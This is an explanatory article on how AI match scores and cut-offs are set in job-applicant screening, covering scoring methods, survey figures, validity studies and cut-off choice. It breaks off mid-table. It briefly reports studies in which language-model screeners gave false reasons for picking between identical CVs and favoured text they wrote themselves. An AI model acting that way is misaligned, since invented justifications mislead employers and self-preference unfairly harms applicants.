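# Match-score cut-offs in AI-assisted candidate screening and the discretion of human reviewers

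## Match scores and cut-offs in the screening of job applicants

A match score is a number, grade or label that recruitment software gives a job applicant to indicate how well they fit a particular job. Examples are 74 out of 100, the words "good match" and a green dot beside a name. A cut-off, also called a threshold or pass mark, is the score an applicant must reach to advance to the next stage of hiring. Employers usually use both within an applicant tracking system, a database for collecting applications and recording what happens to each one. HR.com surveyed 225 human resources (HR) professionals, most of them in North America, for *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025) and found that 78% of their organisations had such a system.

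In 2025, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, asked employers how they automate hiring. According to the *Key findings* chapter of its March 2026 report, *Recruitment Rewired*, employers score CVs and written applications, performance in behaviour games and psychometric tests, and interview transcripts.

The phrase "match score" covers several things. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of research on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that a system may retrieve candidates for a recruiter, estimate whether someone meets the stated requirements, predict whether either side will respond, or recommend an interview. They reserve the word "selection" for filtering or assessment that materially affects access to employment. By that definition, whether a score is part of selection depends more on how the employer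 uses it than on the algorithm behind it. A score that a vendor built to help recruiters find people becomes part of selection once an employer uses it to turn people away.

### One application, from form to interview

An application form for a graduate scheme may open with knock-out questions, which are yes/no requirements that reject an applicant without any scoring. They might ask whether she has the right to work in the UK or holds the required degree. The ICO, which encountered these as "kill questions", does not count their outcome as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. That seems correct for the right to work, which the employer cannot waive. It is less clear for a degree requirement, because someone at the employer chose to impose it.

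The next step is to score the applicant. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an algorithm that analyses what the applicant submitted and builds a profile, using weights the recruiter has set for features that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful. The methods range from comparing keywords to large language models.

The employer then applies a cut-off, sorts the applicants by score, or does both. A reviewer (the recruiter or hiring manager who sees the score and may act on it) goes through some or all of the applications and picks people to interview. The score matters most at this early stage, when there are the most applicants, and much less afterwards. Greenhouse, a maker of recruiting software, shows match scores only for applicants in the first review stage. Tofarides explains in *Candidate Match Scoring*, a help page of the HR-software firm CharlieHR, that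 once interviewers have filled in their own scorecards, those take precedence over the match score.

The number of applications is also the main reason employers want a cut-off. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles in its yearly recruitment drive for apprentices and graduates. Everyone who meets the basic requirements is assessed for personality traits the company thinks desirable, which it believes is fairer to people without relevant experience. This produces a test score rather than a comparison of a CV with a job description, and the ICO mentions no pass mark, but the company must turn away about 99 applicants in every 100 whatever method it uses. Reading each application for five minutes would take more than 800 hours, or nearly five months of one person's full-time work. Workday, which sells hiring software, estimated that its own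 recruiters spent 24,000 hours a year on screening.

Application volumes are also rising. The ICO's *Introduction* notes that applicants increasingly use generative AI to write and submit applications, so employers have more to read and each application is a less reliable guide to the applicant. Automation also offers consistency, because it applies the same rule to every application regardless of when it is reviewed. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment had shortened hiring times and improved retention, but the ICO examined their processes, not their outcomes, so these benefits are only the employers' impressions.

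### Four ways a score governs who advances

If the applicant scores 68 out of 100, what happens to her next depends on how the employer uses the score. Four arrangements are common.

Under a fixed cut-off with automatic rejection, an employer might set the minimum score at 70. The software then marks every applicant below 70 as "rejected" and sends the rejection email without anyone opening the application. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) write in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that automated screening systems in many cases reject an application before any human reads it. A person chose the cut-off, possibly months earlier, without considering the individual applicant.

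Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to compare three hiring systems that give the AI different levels of authority: the AI decides alone, the AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, or the AI makes suggestions and a human decides. In the second system, a human decides on an applicant who scores 75, but the AI alone rejects an applicant whose score of 68 falls below the cut-off.

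A fixed cut-off can instead be used only to filter the reviewer's list. If the cut-off is 70, the software hides applicants who score lower, but their status remains "under review" and a reviewer can restore them with one click. The reviewer has no reason to do so, though, if the visible list already holds enough good applicants. When somebody accepts the job weeks later, a recruiter closes the vacancy and sends the standard rejection letter to everyone still under review, including the hidden applicants.

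In a top-k shortlist, the reviewer receives the k highest-scoring applicants, say the top 300 of 10,000, so the score needed to advance is whatever the 300th applicant received. A score of 68 might be enough one month and far too low the next. A fixed cut-off instead keeps the required score constant, so both the number of applicants who advance and the selection rate (the share who advance) depend on who applies. The value of k need not reflect suitability; it may simply be the number of applications that a reviewer can read in a week.

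Ranking alone does not cause the loss, because a recruiter can still review everyone on the list. In an example from the ICO, a recruiter receives a ranked list, reviews every score and profile alongside the applicants' answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides about each person.

Grades and colour bands leave the most to the reviewer's habits. In an ICO case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks at the greens first, may get to some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Our applicant, with her score of 68, might be an amber, and her chances would then depend on how many greens there are and how much time the manager has. The boundaries between the colours are also cut-offs. Although a human rejects the red candidates,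 the ICO counts those rejections as decisions without meaningful human involvement.

The case study fits a wider pattern. The ICO reports that it frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. It picked its 37 employers because they seemed likely to use such tools, so its findings are good evidence of how the tools work in practice but can't reliably show how common this is across the economy.

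Each of the four arrangements can lose the applicant without anyone judging her unsuitable. If she would have been suitable, her loss is a false rejection. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues in which 88% of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany agreed that their screening loses qualified candidates whose résumés do not match the job description exactly. The figure measures executives' perceptions, not the number of candidates lost, and the survey is now five years old.

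### What the software lets an employer set

Tofarides explains that in CharlieHR's software, a user who creates a new job can set the cut-off, which is the percentage match that counts as a "fit match". The software can then move people above that percentage from the employer's candidate database into a column headed "sourced", where nothing further happens to them until a user acts. People below the cut-off stay in the database, and the setting doesn't send them a rejection. But setting the cut-off at 80 rather than 70 percent still changes who comes to a recruiter's attention. Tofarides offers no advice on which percentage to pick, and the employer can pick a different one for every job.

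Greenhouse has no percentage to set. Its Talent Matching feature sorts applicants into strong, good, partial and limited matches, plus a group that needs manual review. The employer's choices lie further back, in the criteria. A recruiter lists the skills that matter, rates the importance of each, and may add years of experience, industries and job titles. Greenhouse recommends four to six skills, because the score spreads across all of them. (It calls this set of criteria a "calibration". In statistics the word means something else, the agreement between a score read as a probability and how often the outcome occurs.)

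When a recruiter edits the criteria, Greenhouse re-scores every applicant still in the first review stage. An applicant can therefore go from a good match to a limited one even though her résumé hasn't changed. An employer can keep a history of the criteria, with names and dates, to trace which version produced a given label. Greenhouse lists applicants within each match category in order of application date, so a reviewer who stops halfway through the good matches has in effect selected by date.

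In general, an override is a reviewer's decision to advance an applicant below the cut-off or reject one above it. In Greenhouse, a reviewer who disagrees with the label can override the label itself, for instance after reading a résumé and finding that the score misrepresents it. Applicants go into the manual-review group if the software cannot process their résumés or if they have opted out of AI scoring, where the employer allows it.

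Greenhouse states that the feature "does not automatically advance or reject candidates". The same screen lets a recruiter filter the list by category, select many applicants and reject them together. Greenhouse also supplies sample wording for job adverts in which the employer tells applicants that its recruiters and hiring managers "review all output" and make the final decision on each application. Whether they do so is up to the employer, and the documentation describes no check that anyone has opened an application before rejecting it.

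### How many employers score or rank applicants

Published estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, largely because many surveys count any use, even drafting the job advert. SHRM, the US association of HR professionals, reports in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in HR in December 2025 and 27% used it in recruiting. The report gives two totals for the sample, 1,908 and 1,722. SHRM's earlier survey, *AI in HR* (2025), put use in HR at 43%, but differences between the samples are a more likely explanation for the drop than employers giving up AI. The résumé site Resume Genius found much higher use. In its poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, described in Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026), 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring. A later poll by the same site,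 covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, put the figure at 87%.

None of those numbers measures how many employers score applicants. In the poll that Bramwell describes, only 35% used AI to screen or rank applications, less than half of the headline figure. The best-worded question comes from the CandE benchmark, a yearly study of how employers treat candidates. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports that the 2025 edition asked about "screening, matching, and/or ranking candidate applications for further screening or disposition". In North America, 39% of participating employers did this, including 46% of those with 2,500 employees or more and 20% of smaller ones. The share was 19% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined and 27% in the Asia-Pacific region, both from smaller samples. Participants volunteered, so they may not resemble employers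 at large.

Vendor surveys give similar figures. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) found that 43% of more than 3,100 hiring managers worldwide used AI to screen résumés. The later Resume Genius poll is the outlier at 58%, which is 23 points above the site's earlier poll. That jump looks more like a change of question or sample than a change in practice. Together, the surveys suggest that between a third and a half of US employers used AI to score, match or rank applicants in 2025 and early 2026, with large employers at the upper end. The share is much higher when the question doesn't mention AI. In the 2021 survey that Wang and colleagues cite, more than 90% of executives whose firms had a recruitment management system said that they used it to filter or rank applicants.

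The polls contradict each other on automated rejection. Bramwell reports that 19% of hiring managers said AI screens out some candidates under rules that humans set, and 6% said AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters* reports a UK poll of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company. In that poll, 37% automated rejections entirely. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of employers said AI rejects candidates before any human review. None of these figures shows how many employers use a fixed numerical cut-off.

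Some of the gap must come from sampling, and some perhaps from commercial interest, since résumé sites sell to worried applicants. But part of it probably arises because the word "reject" is ambiguous. Suppose a manager filters the list to strong matches, hires one of them and dismisses the rest in bulk. If asked whether AI rejects candidates at her company, she could honestly answer yes or no. She could also join the 32% in Bramwell's account who said that AI ranks candidates while humans make all the final hiring decisions, because a human did make the hire. Survale calls the belief that AI screens applicants out "still not true" in the same article that reports 39% of North American participants using AI to screen.

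When an applicant with 68 points is rejected because the cut-off is 70, four different people may have written the criteria, weighted them, set the cut-off and stopped reading the list there. Each could truthfully say that they never rejected her. An employer that defends the outcome as objective has to show that the score measures suitability well enough to justify a cut-off of 70. Otherwise the cut-off is a judgement that someone ought to be able to defend, and the question is where in the process that judgement is made, and by whom.

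## How a match score is calculated and what the number means

Recruitment software can produce a score of 75 in four main ways. It can average ratings on several criteria, measure how similar the CV is to the job description, predict an outcome from past applications, or use a language model to generate a number. These calculations have little in common, but the reviewer sees the same "75" each time. Zhao and Wei note that production systems keep keyword search and fixed filters even after adding neural networks and language models, so one score may combine several calculations.

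### Weighted criteria

The simplest method is a weighted average. The employer lists its criteria, a person or a program rates the applicant from 0 to 100 on each, and the software multiplies every rating by a weight and adds up the results. With three ratings $x$ and three weights $w$ that sum to 1, the score is

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

Suppose an employer needs a payroll officer, has set its cut-off at 70, and receives applications from Nadia and Tom.

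| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll experience | 90 | 50 |
| Spreadsheet skills | 50 | 90 |
| Knowledge of tax rules | 60 | 80 |
| Score with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 72 | 68 |
| Score with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 68 | 72 |

Nadia advances under the first set of weights and Tom doesn't. Moving ten percentage points of weight from experience to spreadsheets reverses the result. Both sets are defensible. A manager who needs someone to run the payroll alone from the first day has reason to favour experience, while one about to rebuild the payroll spreadsheets has reason to weight the two equally.

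The ratings also depend on judgement. Tom's 50 for experience might stand for two years and Nadia's 90 for eight. An employer that considers two years sufficient would give both of them 100, and Tom would then score higher under either set of weights. A weighted average also lets strengths make up for gaps. Someone rated 95 on both experience and spreadsheets but zero on tax rules still scores 76 under the first set of weights. If the job is impossible without knowing the tax rules, that criterion belongs in a knock-out question.

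### Similarity between texts

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The software computes one embedding for the job description ($a$) and one for the CV ($b$), and then usually compares them by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

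Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths, so only their direction counts. Two lists that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a simple example needs only two. If the job is (3, 4) and the CV is (4, 3), the products add up to 24, each list has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A vendor can display a cosine of 0.75 as 75, or stretch the scale so that scores spread out more.

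This calculation does not check whether the applicant meets the job's requirements. A CV can closely resemble a job description because the applicant has done the job or because she copied the wording of the advert.

Cosine similarity sorts candidates into broad groups much as a language model does. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) took ten real job descriptions and, for each, 25 CVs with high cosine similarity to it and 25 with middling similarity. Nine language models then scored the same CVs. Each model's ranking put between 86% and 94% of the candidates in the same half as cosine similarity had. The two groups were chosen to be different, which made agreement easier, and both methods could still be wrong about who would do the job well.

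### A model trained on past decisions

The third method starts with old applications. The developer attaches a label to each one, such as "invited to interview" or "still employed after a year", and turns each application into features, such as years of experience or the presence of a skill. An algorithm then searches for the weights that best reproduce the labels. In logistic regression, a common version, the prediction for a new applicant is

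$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

where the $x$ values are her features and the $b$ values are the weights that the algorithm found. The formula converts any sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 1.1, for example, gives 0.75.

The meaning of a 0.75 score depends on the label the model was trained to predict. If the label is "invited to interview", the model estimates how likely it is that the employer's past recruiters would have invited the applicant. That may be a reasonable stand-in for suitability if those recruiters chose well. But if they routinely passed over people with career breaks, the model will give applicants with career breaks lower scores, and it will look accurate in testing because the test data contain the same choices. Rejected applicants never did the job, so the employer has no record of their performance from which it could discover the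 mistake.

Another weakness of records of what recruiters and candidates did online, according to Zhao and Wei, is that they mix exposure, preference and qualification. The label is the same whether a recruiter didn't contact a candidate because he never scrolled down to her (exposure), because he expected her to decline (preference), or because she couldn't do the work (qualification).

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) recounts the standard cautionary case, an experimental tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own résumé data. The model penalised résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon eventually abandoned the project. Labels based on what happened after hiring avoid copying recruiters' decisions but have other problems. Tenure, for example, may reflect a group's circumstances more than how well its members worked (Webster, 2025).

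### A language model asked for a number

The newest method needs no training data from the employer. Someone pastes the CV and the job description into a prompt and asks a language model for a rating. Webster's prompt gave the model the role of a recruiter with more than 20 years of experience and included the instruction to "rate them on a scale of 1-100 to help identify the top candidates", with the number before the justification.

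A language model generates text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. For a given CV, "75" might be the most likely rating, with "72" and "78" almost as likely, and the software picks one of them. Webster's format puts the number before the written justification, so the justification can't have contributed to the number, although a model that works through hidden reasoning steps beforehand may have used similar considerations.

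The employer sets no weights here, but the model rates CVs as if it were applying some. Roy, Majumdar and Deb estimated these implicit weights in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). They wrote CVs for 14 jobs in India, each with exactly the required qualifications, and then removed evidence of some required qualifications or added evidence of preferred ones. Four models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) scored each of the resulting 210 CVs 20 times.

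For a mid-level software engineer, the job description required both database skills and automated testing. Removing the evidence of database skills lowered the score from GPT-OSS-120B by about 20 points, while removing the evidence of automated testing lowered it by about 4. The corresponding drops for MiniMax-M3 were about 8 and 2. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removing the evidence of automated testing raised the score by an estimated 2 points, which may be noise. An employer that switches models therefore changes how much each skill counts toward the score, without anyone having decided to.

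### What a score of 75 means

| Method | What the software needs | What a 75 means |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted criteria | Ratings and weights | The applicant earned 75% of the available weighted points |
| Text similarity | Embeddings of the CV and the job description | A cosine of 0.75, or a rescaled version of some other value |
| Trained model | Past applications with a label | An estimated 75% chance of whatever the label records, if the model is calibrated |
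| Language model | A CV, a job description and a prompt | The model generated "75", on a scale with no fixed unit |

If a model is calibrated, about three-quarters of the applicants it scores at 0.75 turn out to have the outcome it predicts. Checking this requires a record of outcomes for many applicants, and the check can go out of date when the applicants or the job change. Only a calibrated prediction can be read as a probability, and it applies only to the predicted outcome, so a 75% chance of an interview invitation doesn't imply a 75% chance of good performance. An employer could turn any of the other scores into a calibrated prediction by recording what happened to applicants at each level, but without those records "75% match" doesn't mean that three in four such people would succeed.

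A score of 75 for one job does not mean the same thing as a 75 for another. If the score is based on set criteria, those criteria differ between jobs. If it measures how closely a CV resembles the job advert, a vaguely worded advert may resemble almost any CV in the same field. A trained model's predictions depend on how common the outcome was among past applicants for that kind of job, and a language model works from a different job description for each job.

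The same score can also mean different things when it comes from different language models, even for the same job. Pagan and colleagues asked nine models to rate candidates from 1 to 10 based on a CV and a cover letter. The stronger half of the candidates averaged 4.83 across all nine models but 7.10 from GPT-4o-mini alone. Roy and colleagues compared the four models' scores with the same models' decisions to shortlist or reject, and found the score that best separated the two decisions for each model. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A score of 65 is therefore on the "shortlist" side for the first two models and on the "reject" side for the others.

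A single model's score and its yes/no answer can also conflict. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's CV an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. When asked for a yes or no, it recommended shortlisting both versions every time. An employer using this model with a cut-off of 70 would therefore reject the weaker CV, while one that asked the yes/no question would shortlist it.

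### Tests on CVs with a known difference

A score's validity is how well it predicts what the employer uses it to predict. The most direct test would be to score applicants, hire them regardless of their scores, and measure their work later. Few employers would agree to that, so researchers have instead built pairs of CVs in which one candidate is plainly better qualified.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had language models write CVs that met the stated requirements of 186 real job descriptions. They then made stronger or weaker versions by adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications. Nine models saw the CVs in pairs and could pick either one or neither. The table shows how often each model picked the better-qualified candidate, with a range where the result depended on whether Claude or Gemini had written the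 test CVs.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

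Most of the errors were refusals to choose. Picking the weaker candidate accounted for only about 10% of GPT-5's errors, but 65% of Llama 3.1 8B's. An employer could send the undecided pairs to a person, but a system that only returns a score for everyone doesn't identify those pairs.

When the two candidates were equally qualified, most of the models still picked one of them in more than 10% of cases. Sometimes the reason they gave was false, such as "better formatting" when both CVs were formatted the same way. Accuracy also dropped on real CVs that people had posted on Reddit, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5 and from 97% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

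When Roy and colleagues removed one required qualification, the average score fell in at least 11 of the 14 jobs for each of their four models, and in all 14 for GPT-OSS-120B. Yes/no answers were much less sensitive. Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate didn't fall in any of the 14 jobs, and MiniMax-M3's fell in one. This is a point in favour of scores, because they reflect differences that yes/no answers miss.

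Other ways of asking the models also had weaknesses. When given a checklist, MiniMax-M3 identified only 26% of the missing required qualifications, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it was shown second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it was shown first.

These tests are easier than real screening in one important respect. In each of Castleman and colleagues' unequal pairs, the better candidate has everything the other has and something more, so she ranks higher under any set of positive weights. Nadia and Tom are each better at something, so nobody can judge whether a model ranks them correctly until someone has decided how much experience is worth compared with spreadsheet skills. People can disagree even about the easy cases. When Roy and colleagues showed reviewers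 from the relevant professions pairs of CVs that differed by a single highlighted qualification, the reviewers did not agree with the intended order in about 20% of 186 judgements.

### Agreement with recruiters

Another approach is to compare the software with recruiters. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports the highest agreement, for a system in commercial use. GPT-5.2 mini labels each applicant on separate criteria, such as whether their seniority suits the job, and its labels matched the recruiters' recorded decisions in 924 of 927 cases. But recruiters gave feedback only on some candidates and some criteria, and the comparison wasn't blind, so a recruiter who left a plausible label alone could count as agreeing. A smaller model trained to imitate those labels matched the recruiters in 96% of cases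 overall but only 72% on seniority.

Similar average scores are even weaker evidence that a system agrees with human reviewers. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) reports that HR staff gave candidates a mean score of 7.68 and a system built on DeepSeek-V3 gave them 7.76, and treats the closeness as a sign of high agreement. But if one rater gives two applicants 9 and 6 and another gives them 6 and 9, their averages are identical even though they disagree about both applicants. The paper also reports how the system's scores correlate with the human scores, which is a better measure of agreement.

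How closely a match score can be expected to agree with recruiters depends on how much recruiters agree with each other. Webster asked three recruiters, with an average of 18 years in hiring, to score three CVs that he had designed as strong, moderate and weak matches for their respective jobs. All three put the CVs in the intended order, though their scores varied. Recruiters agree less on finer choices. In *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference*, Slaykovskiy, Zvegintsev and colleagues (2025) had eight recruiters choose between pairs of profiles that search tools had returned at the same rank. Individual recruiters sided with the majority in 53% to 74% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The researchers work for a company whose product came first in their comparison, so their ranking of the tools should be treated with caution, but they had no obvious reason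 to exaggerate disagreement among recruiters.

Asking a second language model to rate a CV is only a limited safeguard against a wrong score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far models' CV ratings differed from human ratings and compared these errors across 190 pairs of models. The errors were correlated, so when one model underrated a CV, others tended to underrate it too.

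These studies show that the better language models detect qualifications and often come close to recruiters' opinions. But all of the studies end before anyone is hired, so they don't show that an applicant with a score of 75 would do the job better than one with 65.

### Scoring the same CV again

Reliability is how consistently the software scores the same applicant. In 2025, Webster tested the reliability of the free versions of eight consumer chatbots, opening a new chat for every CV. He ran each CV three times and calculated an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when repeated scores for the same application vary much less than scores for different applications. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.90 or more, and most of the others were between 0.75 and 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4 was lower, and Grok 3 and Mistral's Magistral did poorly.

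A match score has a noticeable margin of error even when the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.90. The usual formula for the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the standard error is 4.7 points, so a 75 and a 71 may differ only by chance, and an applicant near the cut-off may land on either side of it.

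Webster also found significant shifts between the three rounds in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, the largest a drop of 9.1 points. Scores could differ more between versions of the same product. Google's fast and slow Gemini models gave the weakest CV scores nearly 30 points apart.

Consistency alone does not make a score useful, since software that gave every applicant 75 would be perfectly consistent. In a second experiment, Webster found that several of the chatbots failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

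The models that Pagan and colleagues used in 2026 were fairly stable. Over four runs, ratings on the 10-point scale had an average standard deviation of no more than 0.5, or about five points out of 100. Developers can reduce this variation, but not always remove it, by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) found that, in tests for exam marking, a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent at temperature zero but GPT-4 was not. The paper recommends marking the same answers again at intervals, to separate changes in the model from changes in the candidates. An employer could do this with a few dozen old CVs.

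### Applications that language models wrote

Language models also tend to favor text like their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the five larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. Each figure is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human-written one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would pick its own about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. The three models the researchers checked against human readers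 kept choosing their own summaries even where the readers preferred the human-written ones, so better writing doesn't fully explain the preference.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated choosing four candidates to interview from a pool of five human-written résumés and AI-rewritten versions of the same five. Depending on the occupation, the rewritten versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

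Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. Letting two small Llama models vote alongside the main one reduced it further, to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3 70B. But voting may make the system worse at picking the better candidate, because the small models have only 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and even an 8-billion-parameter Llama often failed to do this in Castleman and colleagues' tests.

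Pagan and colleagues tested newer models but compared AI writers only with each other. They used nine models to score applications: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same nine also wrote cover letters, as did two small models that an applicant could run on a laptop for free. When the scoring models saw only the cover letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash gained an average of 0.45 points out of 10, while letters by Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, lost 0.53. When the scoring models also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. This suggests that Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect partly because they showed the models only the summary.

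Measurable features of the text explained most of the difference between writers. The strongest was the letter's cosine similarity to the job advert, which raised the score from all nine models, so an applicant can gain points by echoing the advert without being better qualified. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates then lost their places in the top half because of the writing tool, in addition to those displaced by random variation, and an employer could not identify them from the shortlist alone.

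## How a cut-off is chosen and which applicants it rejects

A difference of a few points between two cover letters, or between two runs of the same software, matters most when a cut-off falls between the two scores. Someone has to choose the cut-off, because a scale from 0 to 100 has no point that separates suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. An employer can accept the vendor's default, base the cut-off on how many applications its reviewers can read, ask experts what a barely competent applicant would score, or weigh the cost of a review against the value of what the reviewer might find.

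### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to choose a cut-off is to keep the vendor's default. *Managing Application Settings*, a help page from the hiring-software company Sprockets, gives the default minimum score for a qualified applicant as 7 out of 10. Only account owners can change it, so a hiring manager who finds 7 too strict for a hard-to-fill job has to ask one of them to lower it. HiringThing, another vendor, presets the boundaries between weak, moderate and strong matches, but employers can move them and later restore the defaults. Neither company's instructions give a reason for the preset values. A default would deserve some trust if the vendor had checked it against how people later performed in similar jobs. Without that evidence, an employer who keeps the default is relying on the vendor's judgement about jobs the vendor has never seen.

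Kula's *AI in application screening* describes a more cautious default, in which automatic rejection is off until the employer turns it on. The company advises employers to review scores by hand for a while first. Once an employer has set a minimum score, the software records "Below AI score threshold" as the reason for each rejection, which is accurate but doesn't explain why the employer chose that minimum.

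A cut-off based on capacity produces a top-k shortlist, where k is the number of applications the reviewers can read. According to *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* in Communications of the ACM, an online posting by a large US company drew about 250 applications by 2021, up from about 120 in 2010, and four to six people got a first interview. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, and one reviewer can read 159 applications, the cut-off is 75 when 1,000 people apply and 81 when 2,000 do. A second reviewer would bring it back to 75, so an applicant who scores 78 in the larger pool would be rejected with one reviewer but not with two.

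The Angoff method, which testing organisations use for licensing exams, bases the pass mark on what the job requires. A panel of experts pictures a candidate who is only just good enough for the job. Each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of those probabilities is the expert's pass mark, and the average of the experts' marks is the final pass mark.

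If the match score is built from weighted criteria, the experts could estimate ratings instead. The payroll job from the previous section has weights of 50% for experience, 30% for spreadsheets and 20% for tax rules. One expert thinks a barely competent payroll officer would rate 60, 50 and 70, which gives a score of 59. Another says 80, 60 and 65, which gives 71. The average is 65, but the two still disagree about how much to expect of a new payroll officer. The method also requires that people can judge each part of the score. Nobody can say what cosine similarity a barely competent applicant's CV should have, although a panel could choose some CVs it considers borderline and see how the software scores them.

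The remaining approach compares costs. Reviewing an application costs an amount $c$ for certain, and with probability $p$ it finds a suitable person, which is worth $V$ to the employer. The expected gain is $pV - c$, so the employer should advance an applicant when

$$p \ge \frac{c}{V}$$

If a ten-minute review costs £5 and finding a suitable person is worth £50, anyone with at least a 10% chance of being suitable should advance to review. This rule requires a calibrated probability, which most match scores don't supply. It also requires a value judgement about $V$, the value of finding a suitable person, which is high for the first suitable applicant for a job and very low for the fiftieth. The calculation leaves out the applicant's own loss from a false rejection unless someone decides to include it.

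*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) proposes a related measure, the average time an employer spends for each good candidate it finds:

$$T_{\text{avg}} = \frac{T_{\text{scr}}}{qR} + \frac{T_{\text{tech}}}{P}$$

Here $T_{\text{scr}}$ is the time to screen one application, $T_{\text{tech}}$ is the time for a technical interview and $q$ is the share of applicants who are suitable. Recall, $R$, is the share of suitable applicants who advance, and precision, $P$, is the share of advancing applicants who are suitable. The formula counts false rejections only as wasted screening time, in the first term. When software does the screening, that time is close to zero, so the employer can reduce the average by raising the cut-off as long as precision keeps rising, however many suitable applicants this rejects.

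### A cut-off of 75 for 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are suitable. The scores of all 1,000 applicants follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. A cut-off of 75 is one standard deviation above the mean, so about 159 people advance.

How many of those are suitable depends on how closely score and suitability correlate. The calculation treats suitability as an unobserved quantity that follows a bell curve, and counts the top 20% of applicants as suitable. It assumes that score and suitability are bivariate normal, so among applicants with the same suitability, scores scatter evenly around an average that rises in a straight line with suitability. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) similarly models a screener and a hiring manager as two cut-offs on correlated normal scores. Real scores may bunch together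 or flatten out at the top, which would change the figures somewhat. The correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 in the table are illustrations, because the studies of match scores described so far don't follow applicants into the job.

| | Cut-off 75, correlation 0.3 | Cut-off 75, correlation 0.5 | Cut-off 60, correlation 0.3 | Cut-off 60, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who advance | 159 | 159 | 500 | 500 |
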